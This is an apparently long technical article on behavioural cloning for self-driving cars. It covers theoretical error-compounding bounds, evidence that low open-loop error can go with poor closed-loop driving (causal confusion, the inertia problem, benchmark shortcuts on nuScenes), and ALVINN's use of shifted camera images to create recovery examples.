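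In the hard regime, no parameter setting reproduces the expert, and the policy can reach states that the expert never visits. Some error is then unavoidable, and the recordings contain no examples of how to recover from it. In the worst case, the cost grows as $T^2\varepsilon$ unless an expert supplies actions for the states that the policy reaches.

Between the two lies what the researchers call the "Goldilocks" regime. The network still can't match the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and how often the expert does. The policy's error rate on its own states is then at most $C\varepsilon$. Putting this into the bound with $u$ gives

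$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\min(TCu\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon)$$

The new term is an improvement only if $C\times u$ is less than $T$. For a one-minute run with $u=20$, $C$ must be below 30. If $C$ is 10, the limit on the extra cost falls from 36 to 12.

The ratio in lane keeping can easily be higher than that. By the earlier normal-curve estimate, a human is at least 1 m from the centre about $5.7\times10^{-7}$ of the time, so a policy that spent 1% of its time that far out would be there about 17,500 times as often. Lane changes in a real log would greatly lower the ratio, but the actions recorded during them are mostly wrong for a car that has drifted.

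Spencer and colleagues speculate that the middle regime is fairly common in practice. For this regime they proposed ALICE, a family of methods that use a simulator to find out where the policy goes and then adjust the training on the existing recordings to match. They proved that these methods can reduce the extra cost to the order of $T\varepsilon$ under various assumptions. However, the guarantee requires a limit on the ratio of how often the policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the recordings. For example, reweighting does not help at the edge of the lane if the recordings have no frames from there.

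### When the length of the run stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reconsidered the quadratic bound and found that it can be far too pessimistic. They studied behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the policy falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

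$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from, and $R$ is the largest total reward possible in a run. The horizon does not appear in the formula. If a run earns a single reward of 1 for arriving safely, longer runs require no more recordings, provided the set of policies stays the same. If every decision can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, rather than $T^2$ as in the older analysis.

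Their proof also depends on the first mistake, but it uses the probability $\rho$ that the policy and the expert disagree anywhere in a whole run. The two runs are the same up to the first disagreement, so $\rho$ has the same value whether the expert or the policy is driving. Changing from the expert's states to the policy's states therefore adds nothing to the bound, and the lost reward is at most $R\rho$.

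This is consistent with the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, as the example with 600 decisions shows. An error rate of 0.0001 could mean that about 6% of the expert's runs contain one decision that the policy would get wrong. It could also mean that the policy would get all 600 decisions wrong in one run out of 10,000 and none wrong in the others. The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is 36 in both cases because it accounts for errors only through their average rate. But in the second case $\rho$ is 0.0001, so the extra cost is at most 0.06. Foster and colleagues showed that training limits $\rho$ directly, under two main conditions.

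One condition is that the same parameters are used at every decision. Driving networks meet this condition because one network runs for the whole trip. With a separate policy for each time step, the quadratic growth returns when every decision carries a reward. The other condition is that the set of possible policies includes the expert's policy, as in the easy regime of Spencer and colleagues. Human driving is unlikely to meet this condition because drivers act on information the network may never receive, such as the view in the mirrors.

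Foster and colleagues found that the lost reward can again grow with the horizon $T$ when the network only approximates the expert. If even the best available policy gets a share $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ of decisions wrong, cloning that minimizes the number of wrong actions can lose about $RT\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ in reward. With a reward at every decision, this is again $T^2$ times the error rate. The logarithmic loss keeps its guarantee only under a stricter measure of the best policy's closeness to the expert, which uses the probabilities of whole runs.

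Human drivers' actions also vary, which affects how much data is needed. When the expert's actions are partly random and every decision carries a reward, the number of recorded runs needed to keep the total loss below a fixed level can grow with $T^2$. The number grows only in proportion to $T$ if no single action can change the rest of the run much, a condition closely related to a small $u$.

The formula is also of little use for predicting how a particular network will perform. Ten million parameters stored with 16 bits each allow $2^{160{,}000{,}000}$ settings. If each setting counts as a policy, the bound drops below $R$ only after about 890 million runs, or 15 million hours if each run lasts a minute. There are better ways to measure a neural network's complexity, but the theorem is more informative about how the loss changes with the horizon than about the size of the loss.

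The experiments largely agreed with the theory. Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate a simulated walking figure and a player of the video game Beamrider, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. The loss relative to the expert hardly changed as the horizon grew, and in Beamrider it fell slightly. They also built a simple driving task in which a car moves forward one square at a time and can stay in its lane or shift one lane left or right to avoid obstacles. Performance got slightly worse with longer horizons, which they attributed to the expert's rule becoming more complex. But the car in this task is always exactly in a lane and can't drift, so we can learn little about steering from this result.

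Foster and colleagues concluded that expert labels on the policy's own states can't improve the dependence on the horizon for every set of policies. Such labels can help in particular cases. In an example with two decisions, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but its consequences are easy to correct. A policy trained only on recordings has to learn that first action, whereas one that gets labels after its own mistakes can learn the correction instead. Lane keeping may be similar, since it is hard to predict exactly where in the lane a particular driver will be but easy to steer back towards the middle.

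### Steering angles are continuous

The proofs based on the first mistake require the policy to match the expert's action exactly for long stretches. That is possible when the choice is between left, right and straight on. But a steering angle can take any value, so an output of 2.013 degrees where the driver held 2.01 counts as a mistake. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is then practically 1, so the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is larger than the highest possible cost.

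The proof still fails if errors below some tolerance don't count as mistakes. With a tolerance of half a degree at the steering wheel, the car on the 5 km arc never makes a mistake but still leaves its lane. The first step of the proof fails because the policy's states diverge from the expert's before any mistake is counted.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, made this objection to both earlier results. They pointed out that $n$ examples can be enough to learn a smooth function with an average error of about $1/n$, even though the learned function almost never matches the true one exactly. Rounding the actions to a fixed set of values makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can also compound.

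"The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous" proves that errors can grow exponentially even in systems that appear easy to control. The theorem assumes a stable system, in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert is smooth and always acts the same way in the same state. In some problems that meet these conditions, a policy can have a small error $\varepsilon_n$ on the expert's states, but any smooth policy without complicated randomness will, when run for $T$ steps, have an error of at least a constant times $1.05^T\varepsilon_n$, up to a fixed ceiling. A factor of 1.05 per step doubles the error about every 14 steps. Leaving the constants aside, an error of 0.0001 would reach 1 after 189 steps. That would take 19 seconds at ten decisions a second, though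 this is only an illustration because the theorem's steps don't correspond to any particular length of time.

The cause is that the recordings don't reveal how the system reacts away from the expert's path. Simchowitz and colleagues explain it with a simplified system that has one state variable:

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho x_t+a_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the deviation from the desired path, $a_t$ is the control action, and $\rho$ is a known number greater than 1. The sign $\xi$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and is unknown to the learner. Close to the path, a smooth policy that does nothing when the deviation is zero acts roughly like $a_t=kx_t$. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $k+\rho$ or $k-\rho$, depending on $\xi$. For any $k$, at least one of these factors has magnitude $\rho$ or more, so the deviation grows exponentially for at least one value of $\xi$.

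For example, with $\rho=1.2$, a policy with $k=-1.2$ removes any deviation in one step if $\xi$ is $+1$. If $\xi$ is $-1$, a deviation of 10 cm becomes 24 cm on the other side, then 58 cm on the first side, then 1.4 m on the other side. The expert knows the sign of $\xi$ and stays exactly on the path, so its recordings look the same in both cases.

This simplified system is unstable when left alone. The full proof uses systems with more dimensions that are stable, so doing nothing would be safe. But doing nothing doesn't imitate the expert, and a smooth policy that does makes at least one of the possible systems unstable.

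Simchowitz and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation of their difficult system. As training went on, error on held-out expert data fell while error in rollouts rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system settled by itself and the random errors did not build up. Policies that committed to several actions at a time (action chunking) also avoided exponential error growth, which the researchers attribute to the system's own stability during each chunk. A car is unlikely to get the same benefit, since it does not return to the middle of its lane when the driver stops steering.

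A policy with memory can also avoid the problem. In the simplified system, it can compare the deviation before and after the last step, work out the sign and steer correctly from then on. A driving network that receives several past frames could in principle learn in the same way how the car responds. But Spencer and colleagues warn that past actions are a risky input. A network may learn that a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so after braking once by mistake it may keep braking.

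Better data can also limit how fast errors grow. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary behavioural cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread smoothly enough around the path and the expert brings the system back from disturbances. The extra loss is then at most a constant times $T^2$ times the average error per decision, provided that error is small. Adding random disturbances during recording is one way to produce such a spread.

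### What applies to a car

| Result | Growth of the extra cost with $T$ | Main conditions | Does steering a car meet them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | at most $T^2$ | actions can match exactly | for choices such as which exit to take, but not for steering angles |
| Spencer and colleagues, middle regime | at most $T$, multiplied by $C$ and $u$ | the expert visits all the policy's states; actions can match exactly | many visits near the lane centre, few accidental ones at the edge; angles don't match exactly |
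| Foster and colleagues, consistent expert | none for one reward per run, $T$ for a reward at every decision | one network for all decisions; the network can reproduce the expert | the first condition yes, the second probably not |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, narrow data | exponential in the worst case | smooth policy; the learner doesn't know how the system responds | partly: the data is narrow, but engineers know how a car responds |
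| Simchowitz and colleagues, spread data | at most $T^2$ | smooth spread of states; the expert corrects disturbances | within normal wandering, but not far outside it |

The exponential result assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. Driving differs most from the theorem on this point, because engineers know that turning the wheel left moves a car left, and they can calculate how fast. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner with this knowledge could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable, so that errors would not compound. The extra cost is then at most a constant times the total error on the expert's states, however long the run. The car that settled 0.2 m from the centre behaves this way. However, ordinary behavioural cloning does not use knowledge of how the car responds to steering.

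The paper also proves a stronger result, with growth of $2^T$ for any policy and any training method, when the system may be unstable by itself. That theorem needs a state with at least 57 dimensions for a run of 600 decisions, while the sideways motion of a single car takes only a few, such as its offset, heading and turning rate. With the wheel held straight, an offset stays the same and a heading error makes it grow steadily, so the car by itself is neither stable in the theorem's sense nor exponentially unstable. Exponential growth in lane keeping would have to come from the policy's response, as in the example of the network that steers outward.

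Exponential growth can occur with continuous actions, but it doesn't always. The walking figure that Foster and colleagues tested has continuous actions, and its losses did not grow with the horizon. However, the walking policy had the same network design as its expert, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly, whereas a driving network learns from people.

*Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) describes traffic simulations in which simulated road users learn from recorded histories and then have to continue from their own predictions. Hwang and colleagues argue that models with continuous outputs may be more vulnerable to accumulating errors than models that choose from a fixed set of recorded movements. A continuous model can produce an impossible movement, such as a car sliding sideways, and then has to predict the next step from it. A fixed set rules out such movements,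 but it also limits how finely the simulated cars can move.

Under all the theories, recordings for lane keeping must contain enough corrections from the positions the policy will reach. Drivers make such corrections as they wander normally within a few tens of centimetres of their usual line. This may not be enough, since the comma.ai policy trained only on recordings failed most of its lane-centring tests.

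## Why low error on recordings can go with bad driving

The comma.ai policy that failed most of its lane-centring tests came closest to the human paths on recorded data. An open-loop test can miss such a failure because it measures only $\varepsilon$, the error rate on the expert's states, and not $\varepsilon'$, the error rate on the states the policy itself reaches.

### What an average error hides

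Suppose two policies steer a car along a straight motorway at 30 m/s, making ten decisions a second. At every decision, both are off by the same small steering angle, which would put the car on an arc of 5 km radius if held. One policy always errs to the right, while the other alternates between right and left. On a recording, both have the same mean absolute error and mean squared error.

On the road, the policy that always errs to the right is 2.25 m off its line after five seconds, as calculated earlier. The policy with alternating errors is only 4.5 cm off, because each error to the left undoes the turn from the error before it. If the direction of each error is random, the typical offset is about 37 cm. These figures assume the policies don't react to being off their line.

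In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) drew the same distinction between errors that cancel and errors that persist. They tried to account for it by multiplying each steering error by the speed and summing the products over several frames, so that opposite errors cancel. To their surprise, this measure predicted driving performance no better than the plain absolute error. One possible reason is that once the car drifts, the policy receives images unlike those in the recording, so its errors on the road may follow a different pattern.

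A brief but serious mistake can also have little effect on an average error over thousands of frames. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar average errors on recordings. One completed most of its trials, while the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The network that crashed had also made a large steering error in one turn of the recording.

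A dangerous action can have a lower squared error than a safe one. The output with the lowest squared error is the average of what the drivers did, and *Diffusion-2BC* warns that this average may be an action that no driver would take. Suppose half the drivers pass an obstacle by steering 10 degrees left and half by steering 10 degrees right. A policy that always steers left has a squared error of 0 in half the frames and 400 in the rest, or 200 on average. A policy that drives straight into the obstacle has a squared error of 100. The mean absolute error is 10 degrees for both policies.

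Staying close to the human's path does not guarantee safety either. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about 16,000 path shapes for ones that stay within an average of 0.3 to 1 m of the human's path over four seconds but score zero on the driving benchmark NAVSIM. They found at least one such path for 85.8% of their training examples.

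### How well error on recordings predicts driving

Codevilla and colleagues measured how error on recordings relates to driving success in the CARLA simulator. They trained 45 networks that differed in their training data, size and training method, and tested each one at several stages of training. The networks controlled only the steering, while a program with complete information about the simulated town worked the pedals. Each network was scored by the share of 25 trips it completed in a town and weather absent from its training data.

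The absolute correlation between squared steering error and success was 0.39, so differences in error accounted for only about 15% of the variation in success. Two networks had the same squared error, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

The researchers calculated this correlation from the half of the results with the lowest errors, and leaving out poor networks tends to lower a correlation. However, an engineer choosing between good candidates faces the same narrow range of errors. In 12 comparisons that each varied one design choice, the network with the lowest squared error drove best in only six.

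Changing the test recordings made error a better predictor of driving quality. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included stretches in which a program had disturbed the steering, and to 0.77 with two extra cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right. Both changes add views like those from a car that has strayed from the expert's path.

Different error measures also helped, even with a single camera and no disturbances. Absolute error, which gives less weight to large misses, had a correlation of 0.61. Sorting each steering angle into left, straight or right and counting the mismatches gave 0.65. Counting the frames in which the steering was off by at least a tenth of the correct angle gave 0.64. This last measure identified the best driver in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

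These improvements did not all carry over to harder driving. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 network variants on 36 CARLA routes with an average length of 1.5 km. They measured success with CARLA's driving score, which is the share of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and other offences. The correlation with this score was only 0.22 for the left-straight-right measure and 0.56 for the one-tenth measure. The 2018 study measured success by completed trips, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

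The best existing measure in the new study had a correlation of about 0.61 with the driving score. Aich and colleagues raised this to 0.69 by giving more weight to frames in which the network was uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they ran the network several times with random parts switched off and measured how much its outputs varied. They tuned the weights in their formula, so the correlation may be lower for new networks. In tests with a radio-controlled car on longer outdoor routes, plain absolute error tracked the driving score better than the uncertainty-weighted version.

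### Copying the last action

A policy can also fail in situations that the recordings cover well if it relies on past actions, as Spencer and colleagues warned. A policy can predict most of a driver's actions by repeating the previous one. If a driver brakes five times in a minute, this rule is wrong only when the braking starts and stops, or in 10 of the minute's 600 frames. In an open-loop test, it would be right 98.3% of the time. On the road, however, the previous action is the policy's own, so a car that sets off without braking never brakes.

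A network can learn something close to this rule if its input reveals the last action, either directly or through the car's speed, acceleration or past frames. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the general problem, in which the network relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. In the paper's example, the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can reach a low error by braking when the light is on, without learning to brake for pedestrians. It drives better with the dashboard covered, even though it then has less information.

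To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues used two simple control tasks and three Atari games. For each, they trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action in the input. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The networks without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that received the previous action had lower error on held-out data but played worse.

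De Haan and colleagues cite driving evidence from an experiment that Dequan Wang and colleagues ran in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two networks of the same design received overhead images, and one also received the car's past path.

| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
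| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network that was given the past path predicted the expert's driving more accurately but drove worse, although the collision counts varied widely. Earlier projects, including the one that built the 2005 off-road robot DAVE, had also found that using past frames made driving worse.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs. They then let it act with different subsets and kept the one that earned the most reward. In the two control tasks, a few dozen runs removed most of the damage. This method needs the results of the policy's own actions, which a driving log can't provide. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead rely on being able to choose the state in which a run starts. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation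 Histories* (2020) addresses only copying of the previous action, but its method trains entirely on recordings, so closed-loop data may not always be necessary.

### The stopped car that never starts again

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar failure in simulated city traffic. The network controlled the steering, accelerator and brake using a camera image, the car's speed and a route command.

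A 30-second stop at a red light, recorded at ten frames a second, gives 300 frames. The speed is zero throughout, and the driver presses the accelerator only at the end. If the car takes three frames to start moving, a network that never accelerates from a standstill is right in 99% of these frames. On the road, that network stops for the light, and once its speed input is zero, it outputs no acceleration, so the speed stays at zero. When the light turns green, the image changes, but the network has learned to rely on the speed, so the car doesn't move. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

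"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" tested driving models on a benchmark called NoCrash. Each test has 25 trips in empty streets, regular traffic or dense traffic, and a trip fails if the car hits something too hard or runs out of time. A program with full knowledge of the simulation supplied the training data, all from one town. Training normally used 10 hours of this data, but some runs used up to 100.

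On empty streets in a new town and new weather, the policy trained on 10 hours completed 91% of its trips and timed out on 4%. The policy trained on 100 hours completed only 55% and timed out on 42%. In regular traffic, timeouts rose from 6% to 28% of trips. Codevilla and colleagues also found that failures in which the car had stood still for at least eight seconds before the time limit were more common with more data. They suggest that extra hours can make a policy worse if they add mostly common behaviour and little variety.

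The size of this effect is uncertain. In the new town with familiar weather, timeouts in empty streets fell from 13% to 8% with the larger dataset. Each figure is an average of three test runs, and the researchers found that retraining the same network from a different random starting point could change its success rate considerably.

Removing the speed input would create another problem, because the network needs to know the car's speed to decide when to brake. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to also estimate the speed from the image, so that it would learn to use visual cues such as free road and traffic lights. With 10 hours of data, this raised the success rate in a new town with new weather from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. It did not solve the problem, since the policy that ran out of time in 42% of trips had already been trained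 this way.

### How copying differs from missing states

Recordings contain few frames near the edge of the lane but plenty at red lights. In nearly all of the red-light frames, a network can match the driver by copying the previous action, which is a bad rule for driving. Examples of off-centre corrections help a network that drifts, but a network that copies needs examples in which the previous action poorly predicts the next one, such as a car pulling away after a stop.

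For the NoCrash experiments, Codevilla and colleagues disturbed the driving program's steering during part of the recording and kept its corrections as training examples. The data therefore included recoveries from drifting, but some of the trained policies still failed to start again after a stop.

Covariate shift and causal confusion are easy to mistake for each other because in both cases the policy has a low open-loop error but drives badly, and both appear only when the policy's own actions affect its inputs. De Haan and colleagues even present causal confusion as a harmful effect of the change in state distribution. One problem can also lead to the other. A car that has stood for ten seconds at a green light with a clear road ahead is in a state that is rare for human drivers, though it reached that state from a very common one.

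Removing inputs can help to distinguish copying from a lack of examples. If a policy drives better without past frames, it was probably copying, since removing them would not help a policy that only lacked examples from the edge of the lane. Expert labels on the policy's own driving can help with both problems, but correcting copying this way may take many labels. In experiments by de Haan and colleagues, DAgger, which collects such labels, needed hundreds of them in one control task and tens of thousands in another to match their own method, which used far fewer.

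### Good scores on nuScenes without a camera

Many researchers have tested planners on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded 20-second scenes, mostly from Boston and Singapore. In the usual open-loop test, the planner outputs a path for the next three seconds, and researchers measure how far that path is from the one the human driver took.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues tested a small network that received no camera images. Its only input was 21 numbers describing the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and whether it was about to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison. Its predicted collision rate was slightly higher, 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of only two or three of 4,819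 examples. Zhai and colleagues call the network an impractical toy that could not drive on a real road.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected that the recent path came from a human driver and could reveal the path to be predicted. They removed it and kept the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and route command. They also added a measure of how often planned paths cross the edge of the road.

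| Planner | Cameras | Car's own motion as input | Average distance from human path | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | no | yes | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| Small network | no | yes | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 3.8% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 1.9% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 1.6% |

The small network's paths were about three times closer to the human path than those of UniAD without motion data, but they crossed the road edge more often. Even driving straight at the current speed came closer to the human path than either camera-based planner did without motion data. Li and colleagues found that the car was driving straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, so its current motion usually predicts the next three seconds well.

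When VAD had the car's motion data, replacing its camera images with blank ones hardly changed its planned paths, even though it could no longer detect anything around the car. Setting the input speed to 100 m/s made it produce absurd paths. These tests were all open-loop, so they don't measure how badly VAD would drive, but they do show that a planner can score well on nuScenes while making little use of what is on the road.

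### Tests in use in 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues describe a move from offline measures towards closed-loop benchmarks. Some of the newer tests lie between the two.

| Test | Images | What the policy's output changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | real | nothing | everything |
| NAVSIM, original version | real | the car's simulated path for a few seconds | images and other road users |
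| NAVSIM, pseudo-simulation | real, then generated | how much each generated view counts | the set of generated views |
| Bench2Drive, closed-loop part | simulated | the car's position, the next images and the traffic | the routes and types of situation |

In NAVSIM, the policy receives real sensor data and plans a path. A program then moves the car along that path on an overhead map and calculates a score from collisions, progress and comfort. The score can penalize a path that stays close to the human's but hits a parked car. However, the policy receives no new images after planning, and other road users don't react to it. Aich and colleagues note that the test therefore provides little information about compounding errors. In their CARLA experiments, its score was also a worse predictor of driving performance than their uncertainty-weighted measure.

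Pseudo-simulation, introduced with NAVSIM's second version, adds images generated in advance from positions, headings and speeds around the recorded drive. The policy also has to plan from these images, and the results count for more when the image's position is close to where the policy's first plan would have taken the car. This tests whether a policy can recover from a nearby bad position, but it doesn't show what a small error leads to after dozens of further decisions.

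Zhang and colleagues report that their planner scored 93.3 on NAVSIM's routine scenes and 40.4 on its hard set. The best competing planner in their comparison scored 92.9 on the routine scenes, so those scenes do little to distinguish planners. Without further training, their planner scored 30.6 in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, compared with 27.2 for DriveWAM. The developers produced these results themselves, and scores from different tests are not on a common scale.

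Bench2Drive runs policies closed-loop in CARLA. *EgoFSD* (2024) uses it to test a planner and describes its 1,000 recorded clips, which cover 44 kinds of interactive situation, 23 weather conditions and 12 towns. Developers train on 950 clips and use the other 50 for an open-loop test. They then measure the policy's driving score, success rate and efficiency as it drives 220 routes. The images and traffic are simulated, so a good result doesn't show that the policy can handle real camera images or drivers.

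### The case for open-loop tests

Open-loop tests are much faster than closed-loop ones and can't cause a crash. A computer can process recorded frames in any order and on many machines at once, whereas the steps of a rollout must run in order. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that this speed helps researchers develop new methods, and that the problem is the choice of test data and measures. The rise in correlation from 0.39 to 0.77 with side cameras supports this argument, at least for steering in CARLA.

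Recordings also contain real sensor data and complex traffic that is hard to simulate well. Li and colleagues point out that simulators still reproduce real images and the behaviour of other road users imperfectly, so a closed-loop result may partly reflect flaws in the simulation. Closed-loop scores can also be noisy. In the NoCrash experiments, results varied somewhat between runs for the same policy because the simulator was not fully repeatable.

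Engineers can also use recordings to look for copying before a car drives. Li and colleagues found from recorded scenes alone that VAD largely ignored its cameras. Engineers could check for the inertia problem in a similar way, by taking frames recorded from a moving car with a clear road ahead, setting the speed input to zero and seeing whether the network still accelerates.

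## ALVINN, from simulated roads to shifted camera images

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered the Navlab, a Chevrolet van that Carnegie Mellon University had fitted with cameras and computers. The 1989 network learned only from computer-drawn pictures of roads, seen from many positions, good and bad, although people often describe it as having learned by copying a human driver. Training on human driving followed a year later. Because a careful driver doesn't demonstrate how to recover from mistakes, this training needed a substitute for those examples.

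### A network trained on simulated roads

In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau describes a network with 1,217 inputs. Of these, 960 came from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image that used only blue light, in which roads stand out best from their surroundings. Another 256 came from a laser range finder, which measured the distance to objects ahead. The last input was one of the network's own previous outputs, which indicated whether the road had looked lighter or darker than the ground beside it.

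A layer of 29 hidden units combined these inputs and fed 46 outputs. One output was the lighter-or-darker signal, and the other 45 represented steering curves, ordered from sharp left to sharp right. For each training image, the target values formed a hill over nine neighbouring outputs, with its peak at the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 m ahead. On the road, the van followed the curve with the highest output.

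A program drew the 1,200 training images. According to Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), it had nearly 200 settings, including the van's distance from the road centre and the road's direction, width and curvature. Because the program had placed the road, it could also calculate the correct steering for each image, so the expert was a formula. The developer chose the state distribution and could produce a view from the edge of the road as easily as one from the middle. The training set could therefore include recovery examples, which show the vehicle in a bad position together with the action that corrects it.

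After 40 passes through the images, the network steered within two output positions of the correct one about 90% of the time on new simulated roads. It then drove the van along a 400 m path through a wooded part of the campus at 0.5 m/s in sunny autumn weather. The university's hand-written image-processing program had recently driven the same path at 1 m/s with similar accuracy, on a faster computer. That program had taken many months to develop, whereas the network trained in half an hour.

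The 1989 paper also proposed training on real images while a person drove the van. Pomerleau warned that the network "must not solely be shown examples of accurate driving". It would also need examples of how to return to the road centre after a mistake.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), he gave good reasons for trying real images anyway. Drawing the simulated scenes took about six hours of computing. If the simulated roads curved less than the test road, the network performed poorly at sharp bends. Roads with several lanes would have needed a far more complicated drawing program. Simulation had supplied the off-centre positions, but it had also introduced a shift that did not come from the network's own steering, because the real road differed from the drawn ones.

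### Learning from a live driver

Pomerleau described the new method, training "on-the-fly", in the 1990 paper *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person drove the van while an onboard computer trained the network, using the latest camera image as the input and the person's steering as the target. The network was now simpler, with one image of 30 by 32 pixels, five hidden units and 30 steering outputs. Tests had shown that road following did not need the range finder or the lighter-or-darker signal.

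Pomerleau identified two problems with this method. One was the lack of recoveries, since the driver keeps to the middle of the road.

The other problem came from training on images in the order the camera captured them. If a training drive ends with a long straight, the network receives many nearly identical images in a row. It then loses what it had learned about bends and steers straight ahead everywhere. Developers who train on a stored log can largely avoid this by shuffling the frames, but shuffling does not add examples of recovery.

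Pomerleau's first idea for adding recoveries was to have the driver swerve. In his thesis, he explains that learning would have to be off while the driver steered away from the centre and on again during the return, or the network would also learn to swerve off the road. He rejected the idea because someone would have to keep switching the learning on and off by hand. The driver would also have to swerve in many circumstances, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

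### Shifting the camera image

Instead of moving the van, Pomerleau altered its camera images to look as if it had moved. From each real image, a program made 14 copies that showed the road as seen from a different position or heading. It used perspective geometry, assuming that the ground was flat and that the camera's height and angle were known:

1. Choose a sideways shift and a rotation for the imagined van.
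2. For each pixel of the new image, calculate which point on the ground it would show.
3. Find the pixel that showed this point in the original image, and copy its brightness.

For a given shift and rotation, each new pixel always comes from the same place in the original image, so the program could compute this mapping once and store it. Because it applied the mapping while reducing the full camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, making a shifted copy took no longer than making an unshifted one.

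Suppose a camera with a 40-degree field of view produces an image 32 pixels wide. If the van moves 0.6 m sideways, a mark on the road 5 m ahead shifts by about five pixels, but one 20 m ahead shifts by only 1.3. If the van turns 6 degrees instead, marks near the middle of the image shift by nearly five pixels whatever their distance. A network can therefore learn to distinguish a van that is off-centre from one that points the wrong way.

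The method assumes flat ground, so it works less well for objects that rise above it. Small hills and dips did little harm, but upright trees leaned when Pomerleau applied the method to images from the range finder. He corrected this by moving each pixel according to its measured distance. An ordinary camera image doesn't record distances, so a parked car or a guardrail comes out distorted in the shifted copies.

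Each copy was also missing some pixels. If the imagined van is 1 m to the right of the real one, the right side of its view includes ground outside the real camera's view. NVIDIA later used side cameras to capture part of this ground, but ALVINN had to fill in the missing pixels artificially. The first version of the program filled each one from the nearest visible point on the ground. This smeared the image sideways, so a white line at the edge of the road turned into a horizontal streak where it met the border of the original view.

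The length of the streak was closely related to the correct steering, and the network learned to steer by it. Real camera images contain no such streaks, so the network drove poorly on its own.

Pomerleau then changed the rule to fill each missing pixel from a point further along a line parallel to the van's original heading. Lane lines and road edges usually run in this direction, so they continued naturally into the new part of the image. He trained one network with each rule on the same images of a two-lane road, then tested both on 100 other real images and measured how far their steering was from the driver's. The average error fell by 37%, from 3.5 to 2.2 positions in the row of 30 outputs.

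This open-loop test shows that flaws in artificial examples can spoil a network's steering on ordinary views, which is also a risk with modern simulators built from recorded drives. The test doesn't measure how much better the second network was at returning to its lane.

### Calculating the corrected steering

The driver's steering is the wrong training target for a shifted copy of the image. If the driver was going straight and the copy shows the view from a van 1 m to the right, the correct action is to steer gently left. Pomerleau calculated the correct steering with pure pursuit, which picks a point some distance ahead and steers along the arc that leads there.

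The target is the point the van would reach by holding the driver's current steering over a fixed look-ahead distance. The method assumes that this point is in the middle of the road. For a shifted copy of the image, the target stays in place and only the van's starting position changes.

Let the target lie a distance $l$ ahead of the imagined van and $d$ to one side. An arc of radius $r$ that begins in the direction of the van's heading has its centre at a distance $r$ to the side of the van. The target must also be at a distance $r$ from that centre, so by Pythagoras

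$$(r-d)^2+l^2=r^2$$

and therefore

$$r=\frac{l^2+d^2}{2d}$$

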